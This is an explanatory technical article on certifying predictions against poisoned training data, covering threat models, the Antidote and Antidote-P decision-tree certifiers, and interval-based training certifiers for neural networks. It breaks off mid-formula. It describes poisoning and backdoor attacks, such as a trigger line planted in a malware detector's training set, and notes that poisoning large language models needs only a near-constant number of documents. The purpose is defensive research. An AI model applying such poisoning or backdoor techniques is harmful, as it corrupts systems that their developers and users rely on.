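# Certifying neural networks against poisoned training data: why the method that works for decision trees is hard to extend

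## What does it mean to certify a prediction against poisoned training data?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes, adds or removes training examples so that the learning algorithm produces a different model. Models are vulnerable to this whenever developers gather training data from strangers, through crowdsourcing or online repositories, because nobody can check every example by hand. A poisoning certificate is a proof that the model's prediction for a given input would be the same whatever the attacker had done to the training data, within a stated limit.

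Poisoning attacks differ in their goals. In an untargeted attack, as the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) defines it, the attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to cause errors on a few chosen inputs. The model behaves normally on all others, so most users notice nothing. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that contain some pattern, called a trigger, and gives them a label of the attacker's choosing, so the model learns to associate the two. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of an attacker who adds a pointless line of code, such as one that prints "LOL", to harmless programs in the training set of a malware detector. The network learns to associate the line with harmless code, and the attacker then puts the same line into real malware.

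### What the attacker may do

No proof can cover an attacker who can replace the entire dataset, so every certificate assumes a threat model, which is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make to the training data. We write $T$ for the training set in hand and $\Delta(T)$ for the set of datasets possible under the threat model (the "perturbed set").

Under *removal*, the possible datasets are whatever remains after deleting up to $n$ examples:

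$$\Delta_n(T) = \{\,T' \subseteq T : |T \setminus T'| \le n\,\}$$

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) uses this set to model an attacker who *adds* examples. Subsets can model additions because $T$ is the dataset the developer holds, which may already contain up to $n$ malicious examples, and one of the subsets $T'$ is the clean original. The developer doesn't know which one, so the proof has to cover them all.

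Under *bounded change*, the attacker may alter up to $n$ examples, moving each feature by at most $\epsilon$ and each label by at most $\nu$. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives a clean-label attack, where only the inputs change, and setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives label flipping. Under *substitution*, the attacker may replace up to $n$ examples with arbitrary ones. This includes bounded change as a special case, since a slightly altered copy is one possible replacement.

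Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, define bounded change and substitution in the opposite direction, starting with the clean dataset and letting $T'$ be the attacked one. This makes no difference for these two threat models, because if altering $n$ examples turns $T$ into $T'$, altering $n$ examples also turns $T'$ back into $T$. The direction does matter for removal, where a certificate in the style of Drews and colleagues covers an attacker who added examples but not one who deleted them.

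All of these limits are stated as a number of examples rather than a percentage, and there is a good empirical reason for this. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, and found that the number of malicious documents an attack needed stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. An attacker who can place a certain number of documents is therefore about as dangerous to a large model as to a small one, even though those documents make up a far smaller share of its data.

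Backdoors need one more limit, because the attacker changes both the training data and the test input that carries the trigger. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets four separate limits: the number of corrupted examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. Most earlier defences report a single number for one of these limits, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, tolerating 50 flipped labels is a quite different guarantee from tolerating 50 arbitrary replacements.

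### The property, and why retraining cannot check it

Let $L$ be the learning algorithm, so that $L(T)$ is the model it produces from $T$ and $L(T)(x)$ is that model's prediction on an input $x$. Drews and colleagues call $x$ robust to poisoning if

$$\forall\, T' \in \Delta(T): \quad L(T')(x) = L(T)(x)$$

Certification applies to one input at a time. A model can be robust on an easy image and fragile on a borderline one, so researchers usually repeat the check over a test set and report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs whose correct classification they have proved for every dataset in the threat model. This measure is stricter than the formula above, which requires only that the prediction stay the same, even if it is wrong. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "certified stable" from "certified correct" predictions.

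The formula also treats $L$ as a function, with one output per dataset. Decision-tree learners mostly fit that description, but neural-network training usually doesn't, because it starts from random weights and shuffles the data. The certifiers that follow network training therefore fix the random seed, so that the initial weights and the order of the data are the same for every $T'$, and a poisoned example takes the place of its original in the sequence. The resulting certificate holds only for that seed, so a developer who retrains with a different seed needs a new certificate.

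The obvious way to check the property is to retrain on every dataset in $\Delta(T)$ and compare the answers. Drews and colleagues show what happens with a toy dataset of 13 numbers, each labelled black or white. Their model is a decision tree, which classifies an input by a series of yes-or-no tests, and they allow it a single test. The learner picks "at most 10", which leaves nine points on one side, seven of them white, and four points on the other, all black. The input 5 lands on the mostly white side and comes out white. Would it still come out white if up to two of the training points were missing? There are 78 ways to remove two points, 13 ways to remove one and 1 way to remove none:

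$$\binom{13}{2} + \binom{13}{1} + 1 = 92$$

Training 92 tiny trees is easy, but with 1,000 examples and up to 10 removals there are about $10^{23}$ possible datasets. At a million retrainings per second, training on all of them would take roughly three billion years. On MNIST-1-7, a standard collection of handwritten ones and sevens, 50 removals give about $10^{141}$ datasets and 192 removals give about $10^{432}$. Bounded change is in a sense worse, because if a feature may take any value in a range, there are infinitely many datasets to try.

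(Enumeration does survive in one corner. With a single label flip and 128 training examples, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues could simply retrain on every possible flip, which gave them a ground truth for judging their bounds.)

### Sound and complete

Trying a sample of the datasets, or running the best known attacks, is conclusive only when an attack succeeds. If every attempt fails, a better attack may still exist. The worst damage that any allowed dataset can do is called the optimum. An attack gives a lower bound on the optimum, and a certificate gives an upper bound.

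A certifier is *sound* if every prediction it certifies is robust, and *complete* if it certifies every robust prediction. It must be sound, because a certificate that might be wrong guarantees nothing. Designers give up completeness to get an answer in reasonable time. Antidote, the tool that Drews and colleagues built for decision trees, is sound and incomplete, and so are the interval methods for networks. When such a tool fails to certify a prediction, either an attack exists or the method was too imprecise to rule one out, and the output does not show which.

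### Computing with sets instead of values

Most of the sound and incomplete methods rest on abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analysis runs a program on a description of a set of values instead of on a single value. Each operation in the program gets a counterpart that takes a description of the possible inputs and returns a description that covers all the possible outputs. Chained together, the counterparts cover in one run everything the original program could output on any value in the set. Abstract training applies this method to the learning algorithm, with a description of every dataset in the threat model as the input.

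The kind of description is the abstract domain, and the simplest one for numbers is the interval. Write $[l, u]$ for all the numbers from $l$ to $u$. Then

$$[l,u] + [l',u'] = [l+l',\; u+u'], \qquad [l,u] - [l',u'] = [l-u',\; u-l']$$

so $[1,5] + [100,200] = [101,205]$ and $[1,5] - [2,3] = [-2,3]$. In a difference the smallest result comes from the smallest first number and the *largest* second one. Products take a little more care because signs can flip. The rule is to multiply all four pairs of endpoints and keep the extremes. For $[-1,1] \times [-3,-2]$ the four products are 3, 2, −3 and −2, which gives $[-3,3]$.

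Each of these rules is exact when the two inputs vary independently, but may not be when they don't. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives the example of a network that computes $-x$ and then adds $x$, so its output is always 0. For the input interval $[0,1]$, the first step gives $[-1,0]$, and the sum $[0,1] + [-1,0]$ is $[-1,1]$. This result is sound because it contains 0, but the network can't output any other number in the interval. The intervals don't show that both values depend on the same $x$, so the calculation has to allow for $x = 1$ in one place and $x = 0$ in the other. The result is an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable value and possibly others.

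Over-approximation can prevent a certifier from proving that a prediction is robust even when it is. Suppose a classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest, and interval arithmetic puts the score of class 1 in $[0.1, 0.2]$ and that of class 2 in $[0.15, 0.4]$. The intervals overlap between 0.15 and 0.2, so they don't prove that class 2 always wins, even if it does. Narrower intervals might have proved it. Unlike intervals, domains such as polyhedra record relations between values, which gives tighter results but takes much more computation. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) describes this as the central trade-off of the whole approach.

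### What there is to bound in a neural network

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Layer $k$ multiplies the previous layer's output $z^{(k-1)}$ by a matrix of weights $W^{(k)}$, adds a vector of biases $b^{(k)}$, and replaces negative results by zero. This last operation has the name ReLU (rectified linear unit):

$$\hat z^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \max\!\left(0,\, \hat z^{(k)}\right)$$

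The last layer skips the ReLU, and its output $\hat y$ holds the scores. Computing them is the forward pass. A loss function then measures how far the output is from the correct answer $y$, for instance by the squared error:

$$\ell(\hat y, y) = \|\hat y - y\|^2$$

Training needs to know how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The backward pass works this out from the last layer to the first by the chain rule. Once it has the derivative of the loss with respect to $\hat z^{(k)}$, the gradient for that layer's weights is

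$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W^{(k)}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat z^{(k)}} \left(z^{(k-1)}\right)^{\!\top}$$

Stochastic gradient descent averages these gradients over a small batch $B_t$ of examples and moves all the parameters $\theta$ (weights and biases together) a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \frac{\alpha}{|B_t|} \sum_{(x,y) \in B_t} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\!\left(f(x, \theta^{(t-1)}),\, y\right)$$

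Here $f(x,\theta)$ is the network's output and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The algorithm repeats this step for each batch.

A model with a single weight, $f(x) = wx$, shows how a poisoned label changes training. Take $w = 1$, a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.1$, and a batch with one example, $x = 2$ and $y = 1$. The output is 2, the gradient is $2(2-1)\cdot 2 = 4$, and the weight moves to 0.6. If an attacker has changed the label to 0, the gradient is 8 and the weight moves to 0.2. The next gradient is then computed at 0.2 instead of 0.6, even if every example in the next batch is clean.

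This loop uses only sums, products and simple functions like the ReLU, all of which have interval versions. We can therefore run the training on intervals and end with a *box*, one interval per parameter, that contains all the reachable parameters, meaning every set of weights that training could produce from a dataset in the threat model. If every set of weights in the box gives the same prediction on $x$, that prediction is certified.

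### Two other things that go by similar names

Most work on certifying networks concerns a different attack, in which the attacker alters the *test input* to a trained network with fixed weights, for example by slightly brightening or darkening the pixels of an image. The certificate proves that no alteration within the limit changes the prediction. For a poisoning certificate, the test input is fixed and the weights can vary.

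Certifying a prediction against poisoned training data is harder than certifying it against a manipulated test input. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) gives two reasons: the attacker can change many data points instead of one, and the analysis must cover many forward and backward passes instead of a single forward pass. Certifying that single pass exactly is already NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Training also multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain activations, whereas at test time only the activations are uncertain. *FullCert* certifies against both attacks together, as a guarantee against backdoors requires.

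The other source of confusion is the phrase "certified training", or "robust training", which in most papers means training a network so that it is easier to certify against altered test inputs, not against poisoning. At each step the algorithm takes a trusted training example, draws a small box around it, uses interval arithmetic to bound the loss over that box, and adjusts the weights to lower the upper bound. This produces one ordinary set of weights. It gives no guarantee against poisoning, because the procedure doesn't account for how the weights would change if the training examples were different. The chapter "Abstract Training of Neural Networks" in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* is about this technique. The book discusses poisoning only in its closing chapter, as a challenging problem on which researchers had made a start for simple models, including decision trees.

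## How can a decision tree be trained on every possible poisoned dataset at once?

Antidote, the tool that Drews and colleagues built, runs a decision-tree learner once, on one compact description that covers every dataset in the threat model. This is possible because the learner uses only the number of examples of each class that fall on each side of a possible test. If at most $n$ examples are missing, those counts can vary only within a small range.

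### The ordinary learner, cut down to one path

Tree learners are greedy. They try every available yes-or-no test, keep the one that separates the classes best, and repeat this on each of the two resulting groups. The usual measure of how mixed a group is has the name Gini impurity. If $p_i$ is the share of class $i$ in a dataset $T$, then

$$\text{ent}(T) = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)$$

This is 0 when all the examples belong to one class, and with two classes it peaks at 0.5 for an even mix. Write $T_\phi$ for the examples that pass a test $\phi$ and $T_{\neg\phi}$ for those that fail it. The score of the test is the impurity of both groups, weighted by their sizes, and the lowest score wins:

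$$\text{score}(T,\phi) = |T_\phi|\cdot\text{ent}(T_\phi) + |T_{\neg\phi}|\cdot\text{ent}(T_{\neg\phi})$$

In the 13-point toy dataset from the previous section, the points 0 and 4 are black, the points 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are white, and the four points above 10 are black. The test "at most 10" puts nine points on the left, with an impurity of about 0.35, and four on the right, with an impurity of 0. Its score is $9 \times 0.35 + 4 \times 0 \approx 3.1$. A cut that put one more black point on the left would score $10 \times 0.42 = 4.2$.

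Different datasets can produce trees of quite different shapes, and describing a whole set of trees compactly is a hard problem in program analysis. Drews and colleagues avoid it. A certificate concerns a single input $x$, and $x$ follows a single path from the top of the tree to a leaf, so they rewrote the learner to build only that path. Their "trace-based" learner works as follows:

1. If the remaining examples all have the same class, stop.
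2. Find the test with the lowest score. If no test divides the examples, stop.
3. Discard every example that answers the test differently from $x$.
4. Go back to step 1, unless the path has reached the maximum depth $d$.

The prediction is the most common class among the remaining examples, which is the same prediction the full tree would give. The learner only has to keep track of a shrinking dataset, but it has to run separately for every input.

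### The same steps on an abstract dataset

The abstract dataset is a pair $\langle T, n\rangle$, which represents every subset of $T$ with at most $n$ examples missing. At the start, it describes the threat model exactly. For MNIST-1-7, with 13,007 training images and $n = 192$, the pair represents about $10^{432}$ datasets. Every later operation changes only $T$ and $n$, without listing the subsets.

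Filtering by a test keeps the examples that pass it:

$$\langle T, n\rangle_\phi = \langle\, T_\phi,\; \min(n, |T_\phi|)\,\rangle$$

The dataset shrinks after each test, but $n$ usually doesn't, because all the missing examples might have been on this side of the test. This causes serious problems in deeper trees, where $n$ becomes large relative to the remaining data.

To bound the class probabilities, let $c_i$ be the number of examples of class $i$ in $T$. After up to $n$ removals, interval arithmetic gives

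$$p_i \in \frac{[\,\max(0, c_i - n),\; \min(c_i, |T|-n)\,]}{[\,|T|-n,\; |T|\,]}$$

The left branch of the toy tree has seven white points and two black points. With $n=2$, the numerator for white is $[5,7]$, the denominator is $[7,9]$, and the quotient is $[5/9, 1]$. The lower end is too low, because to get 5/9 we would have to remove two white points and still have nine points left. Dividing the intervals treats the two counts as independent, even though removing a white point lowers both, just as interval arithmetic treated $-x$ and $x$ as independent in the previous section.

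Here the exact answer is easy to find by hand. At worst for white, two white points are removed, which leaves five white points out of seven, or 0.71. At best, the black points 0 and 4 are removed, which leaves seven out of seven. So the share of white lies in $[0.71, 1]$ and the share of black in $[0, 0.29]$. White is always the majority, so the input 5 is classified as white for all 92 datasets, as long as the learner picks "at most 10" every time.

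Antidote puts the probability intervals into the formulas for impurity and score, so each test gets an interval of possible scores. It finds the lowest upper end of any test's interval. It discards tests whose whole interval lies above that value and keeps the rest as candidates. If three tests had scores in $[2,4]$, $[3,6]$ and $[5,7]$, the lowest upper end would be 4, and Antidote would keep the first two tests. Ties need no special treatment, because tests with equal scores all stay in the set.

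Drews and colleagues point out that in the toy dataset, "at most 10" remains a best test whichever two points are missing, but the interval scores are too loose to prove this. With $n=2$, the rules above give "at most 10" a score in $[0, 8.6]$, while the score of "at most 4" could be as low as 1, so "at most 4" stays in the set. Under that test, the input 5 is grouped with four white and four black points, so the analysis is inconclusive. Two of thirteen points is a large share, about 15%. In a dataset of thousands, a few missing examples barely change the counts, so the intervals are much narrower.

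### Merging the candidates, or keeping them apart

When several candidate tests survive, $x$ could end up with any of several filtered datasets. The cheap solution is to merge them into one pair, an operation called a join:

$$\langle T_1, n_1\rangle \sqcup \langle T_2, n_2\rangle = \langle\, T_1 \cup T_2,\; \max(|T_1 \setminus T_2| + n_2,\; |T_2 \setminus T_1| + n_1)\,\rangle$$

The merged description needs a large $n$ because a dataset that came from $T_1$ lacks every example found only in $T_2$, plus up to $n_1$ others. Drews and colleagues give an example that uses the nine points of the left branch, with $n=1$, the input 4, and two candidate splits, "at most 3" and "at most 4". The input fails "at most 3", which leaves the points 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. It passes "at most 4", which leaves 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Joining the two sets gives back all nine points, now with $n=5$. The merged description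 covers 382 datasets, although only 12 were possible before the join.

The alternative is the *disjunctive* variant, which keeps a list of pairs and runs every later step on each of them. This avoids the imprecision of merging pairs, but the list can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree, because each pair may again have several candidate tests.

The run can also branch because the ordinary learner stops early if all remaining examples share a class. At each step, Antidote therefore checks whether removing at most $n$ examples could leave a single class. If it could, the analysis covers both stopping and continuing. At the end, Antidote certifies the prediction if the lowest possible probability of one class is above the highest possible probability of every other class.

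### What Antidote proved

Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on five datasets. Three are small collections from a public repository, one on iris flowers and two on tumours. The other two are versions of MNIST-1-7, one with greyscale pixels and one with each pixel rounded to black or white. For each dataset and each tree depth from 1 to 4, they started with $n=1$ and doubled $n$ as long as Antidote could certify at least one test input, then searched between the last success and the first failure. A run failed if the final intervals overlapped, memory ran out, or it took more than an hour. They counted an input as proved if either the merging or the disjunctive variant succeeded.

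On greyscale MNIST-1-7 with trees of depth 2, Antidote certified 38 of 100 test images against 64 malicious training examples. Those 64 examples are half a percent of the training set and give about $10^{174}$ possible datasets. The successful runs took about 800 seconds on average. For one image of a seven, Antidote proved safety against 192 malicious examples in 90 seconds.

Decision trees have a reputation for instability because a small change in the data can produce a very different tree. The 38 certified images show that a prediction can be stable anyway. The other 62 may also be stable, since Antidote is incomplete and can fail to certify a stable prediction. According to Drews and colleagues, tree depth and the number of poisoned examples affect the method's scalability most. Increasing either makes the analysis less precise, and deeper trees also multiply the abstract datasets that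 the disjunctive variant has to store.

### Flipped labels and missing data

The original Antidote covers an attacker who added examples. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extended it to other changes. Their main concern was bias rather than attack, for instance historical records in which some people received unfair rejections, but the mathematics is the same. Their tool, Antidote-P, lets the user combine three kinds of change:

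- *Fake* data: up to $k$ examples in $T$ should not be there. This is the removal model of the original tool.
- *Missing* data: up to $m$ examples, with any features and any labels, should be there but aren't. This covers an attacker who deleted examples.
- *Flipped* labels: up to $l$ examples have the wrong label.

A user can also restrict each change to a group, for example by assuming that up to 1% of the women in the dataset wrongly received a negative label. Fake and missing data together cover substitution, because replacing an example amounts to removing it and adding another.

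Most of the algorithm stays as it was. The main new part is the set of formulas for the class probabilities. For missing data and for flipped labels they are

$$p_i \in \left[\frac{c_i}{|T|+m},\; \frac{c_i+m}{|T|+m}\right], \qquad p_i \in \left[\frac{c_i-\min(l,c_i)}{|T|},\; \frac{c_i+\min(l,\,|T|-c_i)}{|T|}\right]$$

When data may be missing and a feature can take any real value, there are infinitely many possible datasets. The formula is no harder to compute, because each new example can only add one to the count of some class. Meyer and colleagues also replaced the loose formula for removals with an exact one, which gives $[5/7, 1]$ directly for the left branch of the toy tree. They proved that their intervals are as narrow as possible for each kind of change on its own, though not for combinations.

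Their worked example is a hiring decision based on a test score. The tree's best split is "score at most 3", and of the five people in the training data who scored above 3, four were hired. Suppose at most one Black applicant was wrongly rejected. Correcting that label could raise the share of people hired in the upper group from 0.8 to 1, so the share lies in $[0.8, 1]$. Either way, the tree recommends hiring an applicant with a score of 7.

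Meyer and colleagues ran Antidote-P on three datasets common in fairness research: Drug Consumption (1,262 training examples, trees of depth 1), Adult Income (32,561 examples, depth 2) and COMPAS, which concerns criminal reoffending (4,629 examples, depth 1). When up to 0.2% of the labels could be wrong, they certified 94.5% of test inputs on Drug Consumption, 70.2% on Adult Income and 47.8% on COMPAS. When up to 1% could be wrong, they certified 7.1% on Drug Consumption and 3.0% on COMPAS, and the Adult Income runs exceeded the 96 GB of memory available.

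They attribute the differences to how cleanly the best first test separates the classes, and COMPAS does have the worst split of the three. But split quality can't fully explain the differences, because Adult Income has the best split and still did worse than Drug Consumption. Adult Income's trees are one level deeper, and 0.2% of its data is 65 labels, compared with two or three for Drug Consumption.

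Certification rates also differed sharply between demographic groups within a dataset. With up to 0.4% of labels flipped, Meyer and colleagues could certify predictions for 50.4% of the White women in COMPAS and for none of the Black people. A random search for harmful label flips succeeded more often for Black people, which suggests that the gap comes from the data and isn't just an artefact of the intervals.

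### Where precision and memory run out

The experiments with deeper trees show how quickly the method weakens. These are the shares of test inputs that Meyer and colleagues certified under label flipping:

| Labels flipped | COMPAS, depth 1 | COMPAS, depth 2 | COMPAS, depth 3 | Drug Consumption, depth 1 | Drug Consumption, depth 2 | Drug Consumption, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 51.5% | 34.0% | 94.5% | 83.8% | 8.5% |
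| 0.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% | 23.9% | 94.5% | 55.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 9.3% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 85.1% | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 0% | 7.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

For Drug Consumption, 0.1% of the training set is a single label. With one label in doubt, the certified share fell from 94.5% at depth 1 to 8.5% at depth 3.

Each test in the tree leaves a smaller dataset, but the number of labels the attacker may have changed stays the same. Suppose 0.1% of the labels may be wrong and the first test divides the data in half. All the wrong labels might be in either half, so the analysis has to allow for 0.2% in whichever half $x$ lands in. No actual dataset has all of its wrong labels in both halves. The analysis of one input follows only one half at a time, but at every level it still has to assume that all the wrong labels could be in the half it follows.

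Time and memory grow even faster. On Adult Income, certifying one input against flips in 0.1% of the labels took 0.6 seconds and 0.01 GB of memory. At 0.6%, it took 5,200 seconds, almost 9,000 times as long, and 60 GB. The number of distinct feature values also matters, because each one adds another test for the learner to consider. Adult Income has 22,100 of them, compared with 53 in COMPAS.

Only some of the failures are known to be real vulnerabilities. For 100 COMPAS inputs, Meyer and colleagues tried 10,000 random sets of label flips at each budget, retrained the tree each time, and checked whether the prediction changed. They found a set that changed the prediction for 4 inputs when 0.5% of the labels were flipped, and for 32 inputs at 3%. At 0.5%, about 87% of the inputs were neither certified nor shown to be vulnerable. Random flipping is a weak attack, so some of these inputs are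 probably vulnerable, but these results don't show how many.

### Why it works for trees

A decision tree can be trained on every possible poisoned dataset at once mainly because the learner uses the training labels and features only to count examples. An extreme outlier changes a count by one, like any other example, so a formula with a single parameter $m$ can cover infinitely many possible additions. In gradient training, the size of an example's influence depends on its features and the current weights.

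The learner's choices are finite too. There are infinitely many tests of the form "at most $c$", but they can divide a given dataset in only finitely many ways. For example, "at most 5" and "at most 6" split the 13 points the same way. Antidote can therefore list its candidates and follow each one separately when it needs more precision. The possible values of a real-valued weight can't be listed this way.

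Each certificate concerns one input, so Antidote can also leave out most of the tree and consider only the branches that input could follow. A neural network's prediction generally depends on weights throughout the network, so there is no similarly small part of training to analyze on its own.

The loop is also short, running at most four times in these experiments, yet three rounds were enough to lose most of the certificates on Drug Consumption. Training a network can take thousands of steps, and each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation. Finally, the tree learner is deterministic except for ties, which the candidate set covers, so there is no random seed to fix.

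Drews and colleagues describe learners as complicated programs whose measures, such as entropy and loss functions, require new verification techniques. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their framework handles only decision-tree learners, while many applications use more sophisticated algorithms. They leave extending it to other learners for future work and suggest trying an abstract domain richer than intervals.

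The learners that researchers took up next also had convenient structure. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, certify linear models against changes to the training labels, and they solve the problem exactly for an individual test input. This is easier because an ordinary least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the labels once the training inputs are fixed.

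Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, applied the removal model to $k$-nearest neighbours, which gives an input the most common label among the $k$ training examples closest to it. Poisoned examples can affect the prediction by being among those neighbours or by changing $k$, which the algorithm chooses by measuring errors over the whole training set. The method first tries a quick abstract proof that no allowed removal changes the prediction. If the proof fails, the method uses the analysis to rule out removals that can't change the prediction, then searches the rest for one that does. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with up to 150 poisoned examples, it either proved the prediction robust or found a removal that changed it in every test case. An earlier method, which could only prove robustness, did so in 36% of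 cases.

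## How is gradient training run on intervals, and what has it proved?

Two groups published methods in 2024 for running neural-network training on intervals. Lorenz and colleagues built FullCert. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), which Sosnin and colleagues extended in 2025. Both methods produce a box of reachable parameters.

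FullCert and AGT differ mainly in their threat models. In FullCert, the attacker can change every feature of every training example by up to $\epsilon$, but can't change labels. In AGT, the attacker can tamper with only $n$ examples, but can remove them, change their features and labels within limits, or replace them with anything.

Both methods fix the random seed. AGT also assumes that the attacker can't influence the learning rate, the batch size or the number of steps, so its guarantee doesn't cover a developer who tunes these settings on poisoned data. The nearest-neighbour certifier in the previous section did account for the attacker's influence on the choice of $k$. In both methods, the attacker may still know everything, including the initial weights and the order of the data.

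### One training step on intervals

Bold letters stand for intervals here, and $\oplus$, $\ominus$, $\otimes$ and $\odot$ are the interval versions of addition, subtraction, matrix multiplication and element-by-element multiplication. A single step of AGT under bounded change goes as follows:

1. *Inputs and labels.* Each feature of an example that the attacker may alter becomes $[x-\epsilon,\, x+\epsilon]$, and its label becomes $[y-\nu,\, y+\nu]$. The weights and biases are already intervals, left over from the previous step. Before the first step these have width zero, because the initial weights are fixed.
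2. *Forward pass.* Each layer computes $\hat{\mathbf z}^{(k)} = \mathbf W^{(k)} \otimes \mathbf z^{(k-1)} \oplus \mathbf b^{(k)}$. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two endpoints is enough.
3. *Loss gradient.* For the squared error, the derivative with respect to the output is $2(\hat{\mathbf y} \ominus \mathbf y)$. Other losses need their own formulas, some of them much looser.
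4. *Backward pass.* The chain-rule formulas stay the same, with intervals in place of numbers:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mathbf W^{(k)}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat{\mathbf z}^{(k)}} \otimes \left(\mathbf z^{(k-1)}\right)^{\!\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mathbf z^{(k-1)}} = \left(\mathbf W^{(k)}\right)^{\!\top} \otimes \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat{\mathbf z}^{(k)}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat{\mathbf z}^{(k)}} = \text{ReLU}'(\hat{\mathbf z}^{(k)}) \odot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \mathbf z^{(k)}}$$

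The derivative of the ReLU is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. If the interval for $\hat z$ contains zero, the derivative becomes $[0,1]$.

5. *Combination.* The gradient intervals of the examples in the batch combine into one interval $[g_L, g_U]$ for the average gradient, by a rule that depends on the threat model.
6. *Update.* The lowest possible new weight is the lowest old weight minus the largest possible step, and the highest is the reverse:

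$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\, g_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\, g_L$$

If the box contained every reachable set of weights before the step, the updated box contains every set reachable after it. By induction, the final box contains every model that training could produce. The same argument works for other gradient-based optimisers such as Adam, although the experiments below use plain stochastic gradient descent.

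A tiny network with one input, one hidden unit and one output is enough to show the arithmetic. Its weights are $W_1 = 1$ and $W_2 = 2$, it has no biases, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each batch holds one example, with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The attacker may have moved the first example's $x$ by up to 0.1, and the second is clean.

| Quantity | Step 1, $x$ in [0.9, 1.1] | Step 2, $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
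| Hidden unit | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.472, 0.712] |
| Output | [1.8, 2.2] | [0.819, 1.321] |
| Loss gradient | [1.6, 2.4] | [−0.361, 0.643] |
| Gradient for $W_2$ | [1.44, 2.64] | [−0.257, 0.458] |
| Gradient for $W_1$ | [2.88, 5.28] | [−0.670, 1.193] |
| New $W_1$ | [0.472, 0.712] | [0.353, 0.779] |
| New $W_2$ | [1.736, 1.856] | [1.690, 1.882] |

In step 1 every interval is exact. The data in step 2 is not poisoned, but the weights are already uncertain, so everything computed from them is too. The interval for the output includes values above and below the target of 1, so the interval for the gradient includes both signs. The interval for $W_1$ widens from 0.24 to 0.43. Working through the possible values of $x$ by hand shows that $W_1$ can only be between 0.535 and 0.593 after step 2. The computed interval is therefore about seven times too wide.

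Larger networks need products of interval matrices, and taking all four endpoint products for every pair of entries would be slow. Lorenz and colleagues use a method by Siegfried Rump that stores each interval as a centre $m$ and a radius $r$:

$$m_C = m_A m_B, \qquad r_C = (|m_A| + r_A)\, r_B + r_A\, |m_B|$$

This takes three matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. The resulting interval can be slightly wider than necessary, such as $[0.805, 1.321]$ instead of $[0.819, 1.321]$ for the output in step 2. The group also wrote its own library, BoundFlow, because the layers and automatic differentiation in PyTorch, the standard toolkit, are designed for single numbers.

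### From a box of weights to a certificate

Let $\Theta$ be the final box and let $J(\theta)$ measure how well an attack has succeeded when the model has weights $\theta$. The central theorem of AGT is

$$\max_{T' \in \Delta(T)} J(L(T')) \;\le\; \max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta)$$

The proof starts with the dataset $T'$ that is best for the attacker. Training on $T'$ gives weights inside the box, so the maximum over the box is at least as high as the value the attacker reaches with $T'$. This replaces a search over an enormous number of datasets with a question about one network whose weights vary within known intervals.

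$J$ can be any measure, so the same box serves every kind of attack:

- For an untargeted attack, $J$ is the average loss on a set of examples.
- For a targeted attack, it is the share of test inputs whose predictions fall outside a "safe" set. The safe set may be just the correct answer, which gives certified accuracy, or it may be wider. Sosnin and colleagues give the example of a driving system for which mistaking a lane marking for a person is safe, but the reverse isn't.
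- For a backdoor attack, it is the share of test inputs for which *some* allowed trigger produces an unsafe prediction. The test input then becomes an interval as well.

To certify a prediction, we run one more forward pass on intervals and check that the predicted class's score interval lies above all the others. The interval training run is done once for all test inputs, so each new input needs only a forward pass, whereas Antidote has to rerun the tree learner for each one.

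For a whole test set, AGT bounds each input separately and averages the results. The averaged bound is sound but pessimistic, because the worst weights for one input may not be the worst for another, and a real attack produces only one model. Bounding all the test inputs jointly would give a tighter bound but take more computation.

### Combining the gradients in a batch

The limit of $n$ examples affects how the gradient intervals are combined. FullCert just averages them, because every example may have changed. Averaging would give far too loose a bound in AGT, since most of the batch must be clean.

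For **removal**, the average gradient of one parameter is highest when the $n$ examples with the smallest gradients are missing, and lowest when the $n$ with the largest are missing. Let $\delta_L^{(i)}$ and $\delta_U^{(i)}$ be the ends of the gradient interval of example $i$, computed from its unaltered data and the current box of weights. For a batch of $b$ examples,

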